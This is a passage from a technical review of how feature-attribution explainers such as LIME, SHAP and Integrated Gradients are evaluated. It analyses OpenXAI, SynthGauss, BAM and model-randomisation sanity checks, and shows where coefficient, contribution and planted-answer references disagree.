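| Integrated Gradients, standard form | (0.017, 0.145) | (0.300, 0.006) | 0 and 1 |
| SHAP | (0.017, 0.145) | (0.301, 0.006) | 0 and 1 |

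The standard form of Integrated Gradients agrees with SHAP to within about 0.001, and both disagree with Integrated Gradients run without the multiplication.

LIME can report either coefficients or contributions, depending on its settings. Rawal and colleagues describe LIME, the gradient and SHAP as linear fits to the model over different neighbourhoods of the datapoint. For a linear model, the same coefficients fit every neighbourhood, so the methods differ only in whether they report coefficients or contributions. In OpenXAI, LIME draws 1,000 points around the datapoint, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and keeps continuous features continuous. With these settings, the fitted coefficients approximate the gradient.

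LIME can also sort each feature's values into bins and record only whether a random point falls into the same bin as the datapoint being explained. For a linear score with independent features, LIME's fitted coefficient is then $\beta_i$ times the difference between the feature's average inside the bin and its average outside. Suppose the lender's applicants have incomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, and LIME uses four equal bins. An applicant in the top bin gets $0.8 \times (0.875 - 0.375) = 0.40$ for income, while one in the second-lowest bin gets −0.13. These attributions resemble contributions, and their signs vary between applicants although the model's coefficient is always 0.8.

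Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) point out in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* that LIME standardises the features before it fits its linear model. Its raw coefficients are therefore slopes per standard deviation. If a model has coefficients (0.7, 0.3) and its features have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, LIME's coefficients would be (0.07, 0.15), which reverses the order. An evaluator has to divide them by the standard deviations to recover the model's own coefficients.

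### The published scores match the algebra

This algebra predicts most of OpenXAI's results for logistic regression before anyone runs the benchmark. These are the published FA scores on all eight datasets:

| Dataset | Gradient | LIME | Gradient times input | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 1.000 | 0.910 | 0.205 | 0.195 | 0.149 |
| Adult Income | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.359 | 0.363 | 0.188 |
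| COMPAS | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.209 |
| German Credit | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.171 | 0.172 | 0.129 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.197 |
| Pima diabetes | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.154 |
| Framingham | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.472 | 0.475 | 0.168 |
| Synthetic | 1.000 | 0.822 | 0.555 | 0.544 | 0.155 |

Integrated Gradients scores 1.000 throughout. The gradient and SmoothGrad do too, except on Adult Income, where both have an FA of 0.999 and an RA of 0.998. Rounding could explain these exceptions, because where $p$ is close to 0 or 1, all slopes are tiny and two nearly equal ones can swap places in the ranking.

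Integrated Gradients gets a perfect score because Agarwal and colleagues switched off the multiplication by $x_i - b_i$. With the multiplication on and a baseline of zero, its attributions would be positive multiples of those from gradient times input, so the two explainers would have the same score on every agreement metric. On HELOC, the FA of Integrated Gradients would fall from 1.000 to 0.205.

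The SHAP column also fits the algebra. Its values are within 0.02 of those for gradient times input on every dataset, which suggests that the benchmark ran SHAP with a baseline of zero. The signs support this. All features lie between 0 and 1, so with a baseline of zero every contribution has the same sign as its coefficient. Every top feature shared with the reference then matches it in sign, so SA should equal FA. The two scores differ by at most 0.001 for both explainers on all eight datasets. If the baseline were the average applicant, contributions from features with below-average values would have the opposite sign to their coefficients, and SA would be well below FA.

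The two explainers differ more on metrics that use the order of the features. On Adult Income, for example, gradient times input has an RA of 0.138 and SHAP has an RA of 0.041. On German Credit, they have nearly the same FA and RA, but gradient times input has a PRA of 0.465 and an RC of 0.122, while SHAP has a PRA of 0.505 and an RC of −0.001. FA and RA use only the top 15 of German Credit's 60 columns, so the explainers must differ in how they order the rest. Gradient times input leaves the zero columns tied, and SHAP's random sampling probably gives them small values that break the ties. This supports the suspicion that ties pulled the PRA of gradient times input below 1/2.

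Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LIME outperforms every method except the three gradient-based ones with perfect scores, and they present this as an example of how the benchmark can reveal the limitations of explainers. This is partly right for LIME, whose shortfall from 1 measures a real error in estimating slopes. That error is largest on the synthetic data, where LIME's RA is only 0.433 despite an RC of 0.973. But SHAP's low scores mostly measure how differently contributions and coefficients rank the features of each dataset, so they don't show a limitation in this sense. They would stay low even if SHAP had no sampling error.

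The gradient's scores contain even less information. They are perfect or within 0.002 of perfect for all eight logistic models, whose test accuracies range from 64% to 94%. Retraining or replacing any of these models would not change that result.

### When random attributions beat exact ones

On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 102,209 borrowers, the random explainer has a higher FA (0.197) than gradient times input (0.124) and SHAP (0.140). Gradient times input returns the exact contributions up to a positive factor, so a correct explanation scores lower than a random one here. RA has the same fault on HELOC, where the random explainer scores 0.046 and gradient times input and SHAP both score 0.029.

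Scores below chance require contributions and coefficients to rank features in partly opposite orders. Rescaling the features could cause this. Give Me Some Credit includes monthly income and debt ratio, and such features often have a few extreme values. If the largest value becomes 1, nearly all the others end up close to 0. The model can then use the feature only through a large coefficient. This puts the feature near the top of the reference, even though its contribution is small for almost every borrower.

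SA and SRA rank the random explainer last on all eight datasets because of the zero baseline. With that baseline, gradient times input and SHAP get nearly every sign right, while the random explainer gets only half right. On Give Me Some Credit, halving the SA of gradient times input would lower it from 0.124 to 0.062, below the random explainer's 0.098.

Rawal and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with the same seven explainers, using a linear model and a neural network for each of German Credit, COMPAS, Adult Income and HELOC, and added AXE. They report that the agreement metrics disagree strongly with each other and that no earlier metric reliably separates the random explainer from the rest. They convert each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations an explainer is above or below the average of the seven. This puts all metrics on one scale, but it makes every result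 depend on which explainers are included. Computing z-scores from OpenXAI's published FA values for HELOC puts the random explainer only about 0.1 standard deviations below SHAP, because SHAP also scores near the bottom against the coefficient reference.

Their finding on PGI and PGU is harder to reconcile with the published tables. They report that the random explainer ranks "particularly well" on these two metrics, and they count this against perturbation as a test of explanations. But in OpenXAI's averages for logistic regression on the same four datasets, the random explainer ranks last on both PGI and PGU. For neural networks, it ranks last on PGI on three of the four datasets, and on Adult Income it is ahead of SHAP by 0.069 to 0.068, well within the standard error. Different settings or software versions may explain the conflict, but until someone traces the cause, the claim that PGI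 favours random attributions on these datasets is doubtful.

Whether a metric ranks the random explainer last is therefore a weaker test of the metric than it appears. A metric with a sound formula can fail this test if some of the other explainers measure a different quantity from the reference.

### Benchmarks that use contributions

Koenen and Wright hold that for a linear model the ideal attribution is proportional to the coefficient times the feature value. They reject gradients as ground truth for explainers designed to divide up the output among the features, such as SHAP and the standard form of Integrated Gradients. They think most disagreement between explainers comes from different baselines and different ways of measuring an effect, rather than from some explainers being worse than others.

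They tested this by training neural networks on simulated data with twelve features, where the target was a sum of separate effects of known strength. For each feature, they computed the correlation between its true effects and its attributions across 1,000 test datapoints. A constant shift or rescaling doesn't change a correlation, so the choice of baseline matters less. SHAP-type methods, and Integrated Gradients with the average as baseline, had high correlations. For continuous features, the gradient's correlations were scattered around zero.

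The gradient's failure here is as predictable as its perfect score in OpenXAI. If an effect is linear, the true slope is the same at every datapoint while the effect varies. The gradient then varies only because of imperfections in the network, which leaves nothing for the effect to correlate with.

In another of their simulations, ten of the 20 features had no effect, and the explainers had to identify the other ten. For linear effects, the gradient did this almost perfectly, even with little training data. Integrated Gradients with the average as baseline was clearly worse, because a feature close to its average contributes almost nothing at that datapoint and can drop out of the top ten, however large its coefficient. The ranking of these two explainers reversed when the question changed from how much a feature added at a datapoint to whether the model uses it.

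Carmichael and Scheirer also call coefficients an inappropriate reference for LIME and SHAP. They convert every explainer's output into contributions before scoring it. They rescale LIME's coefficients to the original units and multiply them by the feature values, and they add the average contribution back to SHAP's attributions. If a term of the model depends on two features jointly, they compare the term's value with the sum of the explainer's attributions for both features. The error is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity), so 0 is perfect.

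Their datasets include HELOC, which allows a rough comparison with OpenXAI. Their two models are a generalised additive model (GAM), which is a sum of fitted curves, and a neural network with the same additive structure.

| Test on HELOC | Reference | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenXAI: logistic regression, FA (higher is better) | Coefficients | 0.910 | 0.195 |
| Carmichael and Scheirer: GAM, cosine distance (lower is better) | Contributions | 0.949 | 0.003 |
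| Carmichael and Scheirer: neural network, cosine distance (lower is better) | Contributions | 0.193 | 0.001 |

LIME scores much better than SHAP when the reference is coefficients, but much worse when it is contributions. The two comparisons also use different models and metrics, so the change of reference may not explain the whole reversal. For a curved effect, multiplying even an exact slope by the feature's value gives the wrong contribution. For example, the effect $x^2$ has a slope of $2x$, and multiplying that by $x$ gives $2x^2$, twice the true contribution. On a truly linear model, multiplying accurate LIME coefficients by the feature values would give accurate contributions, and both explainers should score well.

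SHAP's success is also nearly guaranteed. In an additive model, a feature's Shapley value is its effect minus the average effect, if SHAP fills in missing features independently of those present. Adding the average back gives exactly the contribution that Carmichael and Scheirer use as the reference. With either reference, some explainers score best because of how they are defined. These benchmarks are therefore useful for measuring how accurately an explainer estimates the chosen quantity, but much less useful for ranking explainers that estimate different quantities.

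### Who is at fault, and the problem of suppressor variables

In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations*, Rahnama questions how evaluations assign fault when an explanation fails a test. If the reference describes the data, as planted references do, the explainer may have failed, or the model may have learned something else. Taking the reference from a linear model's own formula rules out the second possibility, but the explainer may still have correctly computed a quantity other than the reference. This very probably explains SHAP's FA of 0.195 on HELOC.

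In *Explainable AI Needs Formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection. They argue that features with no association with the target should not be given importance. Coefficients give importance to suppressor variables, which carry no information about the target on their own but improve the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

Suppose repayment depends only on an applicant's regular income, but the lender records total income, which includes any one-off bonus, and the bonus alone. Bonuses are unrelated to regular income. The best linear model subtracts the bonus from total income, so its coefficients are (1, −1). The two features look equally important, although the size of the bonus has no association with repayment. The −1 therefore isn't evidence that people with bonuses repay less often.

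Switching to contributions doesn't solve this. Suppose one applicant has a recorded income of 0.6, including a bonus of 0.2, and another has a recorded income of 0.4 and no bonus. Both have a regular income of 0.4, and the model outputs 0.4 for both. With a baseline of zero, their contributions are (0.6, −0.2) and (0.4, 0). The negative contribution makes the bonus seem to count against the first applicant, although it only removes the bonus already included in recorded income.

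The reply is that the model does use the bonus column. If the recorded income stays fixed and the bonus rises by 0.1, the output falls by 0.1. An auditor who wants to predict how the model responds to a data-entry error in that column needs the coefficient of −1. Agarwal and colleagues take this side, writing that explanations should describe the model and not the underlying data. This shows that coefficients are useful for predicting how the model responds, but it doesn't answer the objection for readers who use an attribution to learn about repayment. They need to know how the features relate to each other and to the target, and the model's formula doesn't contain that information.

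A similar reply applies to datapoint dependence. A linear score is equally sensitive to a given feature at every datapoint, so its local and global sensitivities are identical. If an attribution is supposed to report sensitivity, then one attribution is right for every applicant, and a metric that always favours it is correct. On this reading, Rawal and colleagues' objection to a fixed reference fails.

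The reply holds only partly for the predicted probability. The order and signs of the slopes are the same for every applicant, but their sizes vary. An applicant with a repayment probability of 0.95 has slopes about a fifth as large as one with a probability of 0.5, since $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$ and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The coefficient reference and the agreement metrics both leave out this difference.

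### The reference depends on what the attribution claims

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that people can read the same vector of numbers as a prediction of how the output responds to small changes, a ranking of features by importance, or a selection of the features that matter. Evaluators need to choose a reading, based on what people will use the explanation for, before they can call it accurate. Evaluation metrics therefore often disagree because they test different readings, and further measurement won't show which metric is correct.

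Two of the metrics they analyse show how this works on a linear model. Explanation infidelity shifts the datapoint by a random vector $I$ and compares the change in the score with the change that the attribution $\phi$ predicts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\phi \cdot I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big].$$

A linear score changes by $\beta \cdot I$ under a shift $I$, so the coefficients have zero infidelity at every datapoint. If the shifts vary in all directions, no other attribution has zero infidelity.

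Faithfulness correlation instead replaces a set of features with their baseline values and correlates the change in the score with the sum of the attributions for those features. At the datapoint (0.1, 2), with a baseline of zero, replacing each feature separately lowers the score of the model with coefficients (0.7, 0.3) by 0.07 and 0.60. The contributions equal these changes, so their correlation is 1. The coefficients have a correlation of −1, because the feature with the larger coefficient produces the smaller change. Neither metric takes a reference explanation as input, yet each one favors either coefficients or contributions.

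Shanklin and colleagues apply the argument to the notices that American lenders must send when they reject an applicant. The law requires a notice to state the principal reasons for the decision, and the official interpretation gives two example methods for finding them. One selects the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing score. The other uses the average of all applicants. In a linear scoring model, both methods rank contributions rather than coefficients and differ only in the baseline.

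The choice of baseline can change the reasons given for a rejection. A procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo ranks factors by their Shapley values relative to an approved reference profile. For a linear score, these values are the contributions. In the researchers' example, the profile has a favourable value, at the 75th percentile, for each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a profile close to the approval threshold, because a rejected applicant needs to know where the application fell short.

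Suppose the lender rejects an applicant who has 0.5 for income, 0.9 for debt, 0.2 for years in the job and 0.4 for savings. The table compares this applicant with a typical borrower just above the threshold, who has 0.5 on every feature, and with a strong borrower, who has 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 in the same order.

| Baseline | Income | Debt | Years in job | Savings | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
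| Just above the threshold | 0 | −0.20 | −0.09 | −0.01 | Debt |
| Strong borrower | −0.32 | −0.30 | −0.15 | −0.04 | Income |

Debt is the main reason for this applicant's rejection when the reference is the threshold profile, but income is the main reason when the reference is the strong profile, even though the applicant earns as much as people the lender approves. A lender that based its notices on the coefficients would give income as the main reason for every rejection, including that of the applicant with the highest income.

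## Data with planted answers

A neural network has no coefficients to compare an attribution with, so many evaluators construct a dataset in which they choose the features that determine each label. They then train a model on it and treat those planted features as the correct explanation. The planted features can differ between datapoints, so a metric that uses them as its reference can satisfy datapoint dependence. But the evaluator chooses them before training any model, so the same attributions score best for every model and the metric fails model dependence.

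### A correct attribution marked wrong

Suppose repayment depends only on income and debt, but savings closely follow income, and people with many years in their job have little debt. A model could then be very accurate using only savings and years in job. An attribution that correctly ranks those two features first has an FA of 0 at $K = 2$ against the planted reference. The random explainer averages 0.5, and an attribution that incorrectly ranks income and debt first gets 1.

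Agarwal and colleagues give a similar example with four features, A to D. They credit the objection to Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, who raised it in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) for graph neural networks, models that take nodes and connections as input. Benchmark graphs for these models often contain a planted motif, a small pattern of nodes that the explainer is supposed to find.

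A model can ignore the planted motif even when no other feature correlates with it. For example, a model that has to distinguish motif A from motif B can detect only B and predict A by default. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes such a case, in which the default comes from the model's bias terms and no explainer can find motif A. The model may also need only part of the motif. In a popular benchmark where the motif is a house, *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that for several types of node, the square or the triangle alone leads to the correct prediction about as reliably as the whole house.

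High scores on planted answers can also be misleading. According to *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), trivial baselines such as choosing a random node or edge can recover the planted answer in some existing datasets.

### SynthGauss and its theorem

Agarwal and colleagues designed the data generator SynthGauss to guarantee that accurate models follow the planted reference. With their settings of 20 features and ten clusters, the generator works as follows.

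1. Each cluster gets a centre. The centre of cluster $k$ has the value 6 on feature $k$ and 0 on all others.
2. Each datapoint belongs to a random cluster. Its 20 values come from independent Gaussians around the cluster's centre, with a standard deviation of 1.
3. Each cluster gets a mask $m_k$, which includes each feature with probability 1/4, and a vector of weights $w_k$ between −1 and 1. A mask contains five features on average.
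4. Each datapoint gets the probability $1/(1+e^{-(w_k \odot m_k)\cdot x})$, where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, so only masked features count. The label is 1 if this probability is above the median for the whole dataset.

The mask therefore supplies the planted features for every datapoint in a cluster, and the weights supply their order and signs.

The theorem states that if the features are independent, the clusters are well separated, and each cluster has a single ground truth explanation, then the most accurate model follows that explanation in every cluster. Agarwal and colleagues argue by contradiction. If the most accurate model had different top features from the planted ones in some cluster, one could construct a more accurate model with the planted top features.

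They don't derive the claim that the second model is more accurate, and it is false in general. Accuracy depends only on whether the predicted probability is above or below 1/2. Consider a model that gets every label right but whose confidence depends on feature 17, which is outside the mask. It outputs $0.6 + 0.3\,\sigma(x_{17})$ when the label is 1 and $0.4 - 0.3\,\sigma(x_{17})$ when it is 0, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Feature 17 is the only feature with a nonzero slope at almost every datapoint, yet a model whose top features are the planted ones could at best match this model's accuracy. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model, because it rewards confident correct predictions, but the model is still a counterexample because the theorem is about accuracy, not training.

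A more practical problem is that the model has to identify which cluster a datapoint belongs to. For example, suppose there are three features and two clusters, centred at (6, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0). Both clusters' masks contain only the third feature, with a weight of 1 in the first cluster and −1 in the second. The label is then 1 if $x_3 > 0$ in the first cluster and if $x_3 < 0$ in the second. A model that uses only the planted feature is right half the time. A model that also compares $x_1$ with $x_2$ is right almost every time, so the most accurate model must use features outside the mask.

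The same happens in SynthGauss. Feature $k$ identifies cluster $k$ but has only a 1/4 chance of being in that cluster's mask, so the identifying feature is outside the mask in an average of 7.5 of the ten clusters.

The planted reference can still be right about slopes. Deep inside a cluster, a small change in $x_1$ doesn't make the datapoint look like a member of another cluster, so the slope for $x_1$ can be zero. SHAP and the standard form of Integrated Gradients compare the datapoint with others that may be far away, so they can correctly give $x_1$ credit, which would be marked as an error under the planted reference. Like the coefficient reference, the planted reference favours slopes over amounts.

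The theorem's first condition also fails for these data. The features are independent within each cluster, but the proof defines independence over the whole dataset. A datapoint with $x_1$ near 6 almost certainly has $x_2$ near 0, so each feature carries information about the other.

### Models that are only nearly optimal

The main text extends the theorem about the most accurate model to "any accurate model", which doesn't follow. In a cluster where the masked weights are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and half the labels are 1, swapping the two largest weights turns the weight vector by about 12.6 degrees. For Gaussian data like these, the share of predictions that change is the angle divided by 180 degrees, or 7%. A model with the swapped weights would be 93% accurate, but its exact explanation would have an RA of 0 at $K = 2$. Dropping the weakest feature would lower accuracy by only 2.5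 percentage points.

Agarwal and colleagues report test accuracies on the synthetic data of 90.32% for their neural network and 81.76% for their logistic regression. The best possible accuracy is close to 100%, because the clusters hardly overlap and the labels contain no noise. Neither model meets the theorem's condition, and the network makes enough errors that it could have swapped the top two features in every cluster like the one above.

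The logistic model has one set of coefficients for all ten clusters, so it couldn't match ten different masks. Its published scores on the synthetic data use those coefficients as the reference. For the neural network, the tables include PGI, PGU and stability measures, but not agreement with the masks. The published results therefore don't test any explainer against the planted reference that SynthGauss was built to provide.

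Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) attempted the same thing earlier with XAI-Bench, a set of synthetic datasets for testing LIME, SHAP and other explainers. Agarwal and colleagues reasonably object that models trained on its data may not follow the planted explanations, but this objection also applies to SynthGauss.

### Making a model depend on known features

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modify a real dataset so that a model can't be accurate without using the planted features. Their running example is X-ray images with and without cancer. They first keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original image then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. Next they alter the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive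 one. A model with expected accuracy above the bound must be using the watermark.

At $r = 0.5$, the original image contains no information about the new label. The test set in the main experiment has 200 images per pair of classes, so a model that ignored the planted change would have less than one chance in $10^{43}$ of labeling 95% of them correctly.

The reference has to include every region that an alteration might have changed, even regions left unchanged in the image being explained. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A model can predict "negative" because the top is empty, so an attribution to the top is correct even though nothing was added there. This is the default-answer problem from the graph benchmarks, and Zhou and colleagues solve it by using the union of all these regions as the reference.

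They trained 100 image classifiers on pairs of similar bird species, with random labels and one of five alterations: blurring, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. For the roughly 70% of models with test accuracy above 95%, close to 100% of the total absolute attribution should fall inside the altered region. None of the five explainers (the gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with 69% on average when the region covered 40% of the image. Attribution spread at random would put 40% there, so SHAP was about halfway between chance and a perfect score.

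A text experiment gave an even weaker result. Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Because the labels were random, the model had to be using the articles to reach its accuracy of over 97%. They tested the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word counts in its summary of the text. People sometimes read these weights as attributions. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention.

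This is much better evidence against the explainers than a low score on unverified planted data. But the share of attribution inside the region still has a fixed optimum, so an attribution inside the region would get the best score even for an untrained model that doesn't use the region. The accuracy check protects the evaluation by excluding models for which the reference would be wrong.

The protection weakens as the original image becomes informative. Using Shapley values for accuracy, Zhou and colleagues calculate that the region's correct share for a near-perfect model is at least $1.5 - r$. The share is 100% at $r = 0.5$, but can be as low as 70% at $r = 0.8$ and 50% at $r = 1$, where the labels are unchanged. Two equally accurate models can then rely on the region to different extents, and the planted reference can't be used to tell which attribution fits which model.

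### Rewarding attributions for falling on the object

Many image tests that score attributions by how well they highlight the labelled object omit this check. Zhou and colleagues object that agreement with human judgement only makes an explanation plausible, because a model can reach the same answer as a person in a different way.

Using the background instead of the animal as the reference doesn't help if nobody checks which one the model relies on. In a dataset of dogs and birds from Adebayo and colleagues (2020), the background predicts the label perfectly, and they treated it as the correct explanation. But a model that Zhou and colleagues trained on these data was accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together, so neither region is a safe reference for such a model.

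### BAM: scoring the contrast between two models

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) compares attributions between two cases instead of fixing the correct attribution for an image. It works out in which case a region should matter more, then tests whether the explainer's attributions differ in that direction. The scores in its benchmark, BAM, therefore depend on how attributions respond to the model and the datapoint.

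The dataset has 100,000 images, made by pasting objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object class appears equally often in every scene class. Yang and Kim trained two networks on these images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. They then removed either the object or the scene.

| Network | Object in scene | Scene only | Object on grey |
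|---|---|---|---|
| Names the object | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Names the scene | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

With ten classes, chance accuracy is 10%. The first network relies heavily on the object, while the second hardly uses it. A test that scores attributions higher when they fall on the dog would favour the same attribution for both networks.

Let $g_c(f, x)$ be the average attribution of the pixels in region $c$, after rescaling all attributions to between 0 and 1, and let $G_c(f)$ be the average of $g_c(f, x)$ over correctly classified images. Yang and Kim define three scores.

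- The model contrast score (MCS) compares two models on the same images. It is $G_c(f_1) - G_c(f_2)$, where the region matters more to $f_1$. Higher is better.
- The input dependence rate (IDR) compares two images for the scene network, one with a pasted object and one without. It is the share of image pairs where the region gets a lower attribution when it shows the object than when it shows the original scene.
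- The input independence rate (IIR) compares two images that produce nearly the same output. It is the share of pairs where the region's attribution changes by less than 10%.

For IIR, Yang and Kim start with the pixels of a dog and adjust them by gradient descent until adding the dog barely affects the model's output. In one example, an output with an overall size of 31.9 changed by 0.2.

MCS depends on the model by construction. It is highest when the object gets high attributions for the object network and low ones for the scene network, and exchanging the networks reverses this. An explainer that returns the same attribution for every model gets an MCS of 0, even if its attribution maps look sensible. IIR can't detect that failure, because any fixed nonzero attribution gets a perfect score of 100%. IIR therefore needs to be read together with the other two scores. All three use only a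 region's average attribution, so they don't measure whether an explainer identifies the important pixels inside it.

### Results on BAM

TCAV had the highest MCS. It measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that the user defines with example images, and is not a feature attribution method. GradCAM, which builds a coarse map of important areas from the network's last convolutional layer, was a close second, and SmoothGrad was third. Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient that tends to highlight edges, gave similar attributions even when the object's importance changed.

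GradCAM and the plain gradient did best on IDR, where random regions score about 50%. They were also the exceptions on IIR, where most other explainers gave the added dog much higher attributions in over 80% of the images, although the dog had almost no effect on the output. But the gradient had a low MCS, so it could rank near the top or near the bottom depending on which of the three scores an evaluator used. Yang and Kim conclude that users should choose the score that fits their purpose.

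The IIR result partly repeats the conflict between slopes and amounts. Adding (0.6, −1.4) to the datapoint (0.5, 0.5) doesn't change the output of the linear model with coefficients (0.7, 0.3), because the effects of the two changes cancel. With a baseline of zero, however, the exact contributions change from (0.35, 0.15) to (0.77, −0.27). Yang and Kim keep only positive attributions, so the region's average before rescaling would rise from 0.25 to 0.385, or by 54%. The exact contributions would fail the test, while the gradient would pass. The low scores of gradient times input and Integrated Gradients may therefore partly reflect what these methods measure, not only mistakes.

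Yang and Kim also tried to create finer differences between models. They trained ten scene networks, adding a dog to every image of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. The dog should become less useful as it becomes more common. They checked this by removing the dog from the bamboo forest images, which always had one in training. Accuracy fell by 14 to 21 points when the dog appeared in one to six classes, with no steady trend, and by at most two points when it appeared in seven or more. These drops support two groups of models but not a ranking of all ten, so an explainer could match them quite well just by separating the two groups.

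### How well verified are BAM's planted answers?

Zhou and colleagues counter that a network trained to name the scene can always rely on the scene alone, even if an object also predicts the label. They accept that Yang and Kim tested for this by removing parts of the images, but point out that the altered images differ from the training data. Accuracy might therefore drop because the input is unfamiliar, and not because the network lost a feature it had used.

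This objection is strongest for the ten networks with the dog. The bamboo forest alone predicts its label perfectly, so a network doesn't need to use the dog. Every bamboo forest in these networks' training images also contained a dog, so a forest without one is unlike anything they were trained on.

This objection is weaker against the comparison of the object network with the scene network. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the scene gives no information about which object was pasted in. The object network's 91.1% accuracy must therefore come from the object, just as a model must use the watermark when Zhou and colleagues assign labels at random. Any network given only the scene would identify the object with about 10% accuracy, whether or not the input was familiar.

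Their point that a pasted object leaves its outline in the surrounding scene does apply here. Because of that outline, the network could recognise a dog partly from pixels just outside it. Attributions to those pixels would be correct, but MCS would give no credit for them.

### A planted benchmark from 2025

Despite these warnings, newer benchmarks don't always verify the model. *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (Moustafa, 2025) generates tables with 48 features and 10,000 datapoints. Twelve rules, from linear formulas to clusters, determine the labels. Each dataset applies several rules, each to a different group of datapoints, and stores the rule and features behind every label as the planted reference.

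Moustafa trained a standard model, such as a random forest, on each of 4,082 datasets and kept eleven that range from the worst model performance to the best. These eleven cover a useful range of difficulty, but they deliberately include datasets that the model learned poorly, and on those the model is least likely to follow the planted rule. The paper describes no check that the model uses the planted features.

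The score combines how many planted features an explainer finds, how many false ones it adds and how well it orders them. Moustafa checked the score by introducing increasing numbers of errors into the planted answers, and it behaved as intended. This shows that the score detects departures from the reference, but the reference could still be wrong for the model.

The groups raise the same difficulty as the clusters in SynthGauss. A model can apply the right rule only if the features identify a datapoint's group, and Moustafa doesn't say whether they do. If they don't, even the best possible model has to combine the rules, and its correct attributions will include features that the benchmark counts as false.

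## Tests of the metrics themselves

BAM compares two networks trained on different tasks, while a cruder test compares a trained network with an untrained copy. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this cruder test for image explainers, and later work on metrics draws on it.

### Destroying the model to test the explainer

Adebayo and colleagues used two procedures. The first replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised them, with training accuracy above 95% but test accuracy no better than chance. In both, they compare an explainer's attributions for the original network with those for the randomised or newly trained one, on the same images. If the two sets are nearly the same,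 the explainer's output doesn't depend on what the network learned, so a developer can't use it to debug the network.

The gradient and GradCAM passed because their attributions changed. Guided Backpropagation failed the weight test because its attributions stayed almost the same however many layers were randomized. Its attributions also look much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model. For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. With signs kept, the rank correlation with the original attributions in a large image network fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, much of the similarity remained.

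This procedure tests explainers, not metrics. It changes the model and records whether the attributions change, but doesn't measure whether either attribution is correct. The random explainer would pass easily, since it returns a new vector every time. Evaluators have nevertheless turned the procedure into a metric, in which lower similarity between the two attributions counts as better.

### Why a correct attribution can fail

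Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that this metric rewards noise. A common measure of the similarity between two attribution maps, SSIM, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of matching patches in the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a constant. Pure noise has a covariance of zero, which makes the factor very small. A low similarity can therefore come from the change of model or from noise in the explainer, and the score doesn't separate the two. Gradients in these networks resemble noise, which helps to explain the gradient's good result.

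The other objection is that a correct attribution should often stay partly the same when a network's weights are randomised. Randomising from the top layer down leaves the lower layers intact at first. If the output of those layers doesn't depend on a pixel, the output of the layers above can't depend on it either, whether their weights are trained or random. The pixel's correct attribution is therefore zero before and after the upper layers are randomised.

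The same thing can happen in a linear model with every coefficient randomised. If the new coefficients are drawn with absolute values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the baseline is zero, then at the datapoint (0.1, 2) from the two-feature example, $X_2$ makes the larger contribution in absolute value for 97.5% of the random models, because its value is 20 times as large. Exact contributions would therefore nearly always keep their order, so an evaluator who ignored signs would fail an explainer that makes no errors.

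The result also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that when an image contains only a digit, an attribution for an untrained network may highlight the digit, which is also what a correct attribution for the trained network would highlight. They therefore built tasks where the two should differ. In one, every image contained a digit and some also contained a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape, each with 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one. It highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps differed from the one for an untrained network. They still accept that an explainer must depend on the model, but they doubt that the original test is strong enough to choose between explainers.

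*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that even the method of drawing the random weights affects the test's result. With one common method, every explainer in the study that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified was sensitive to the randomisation.

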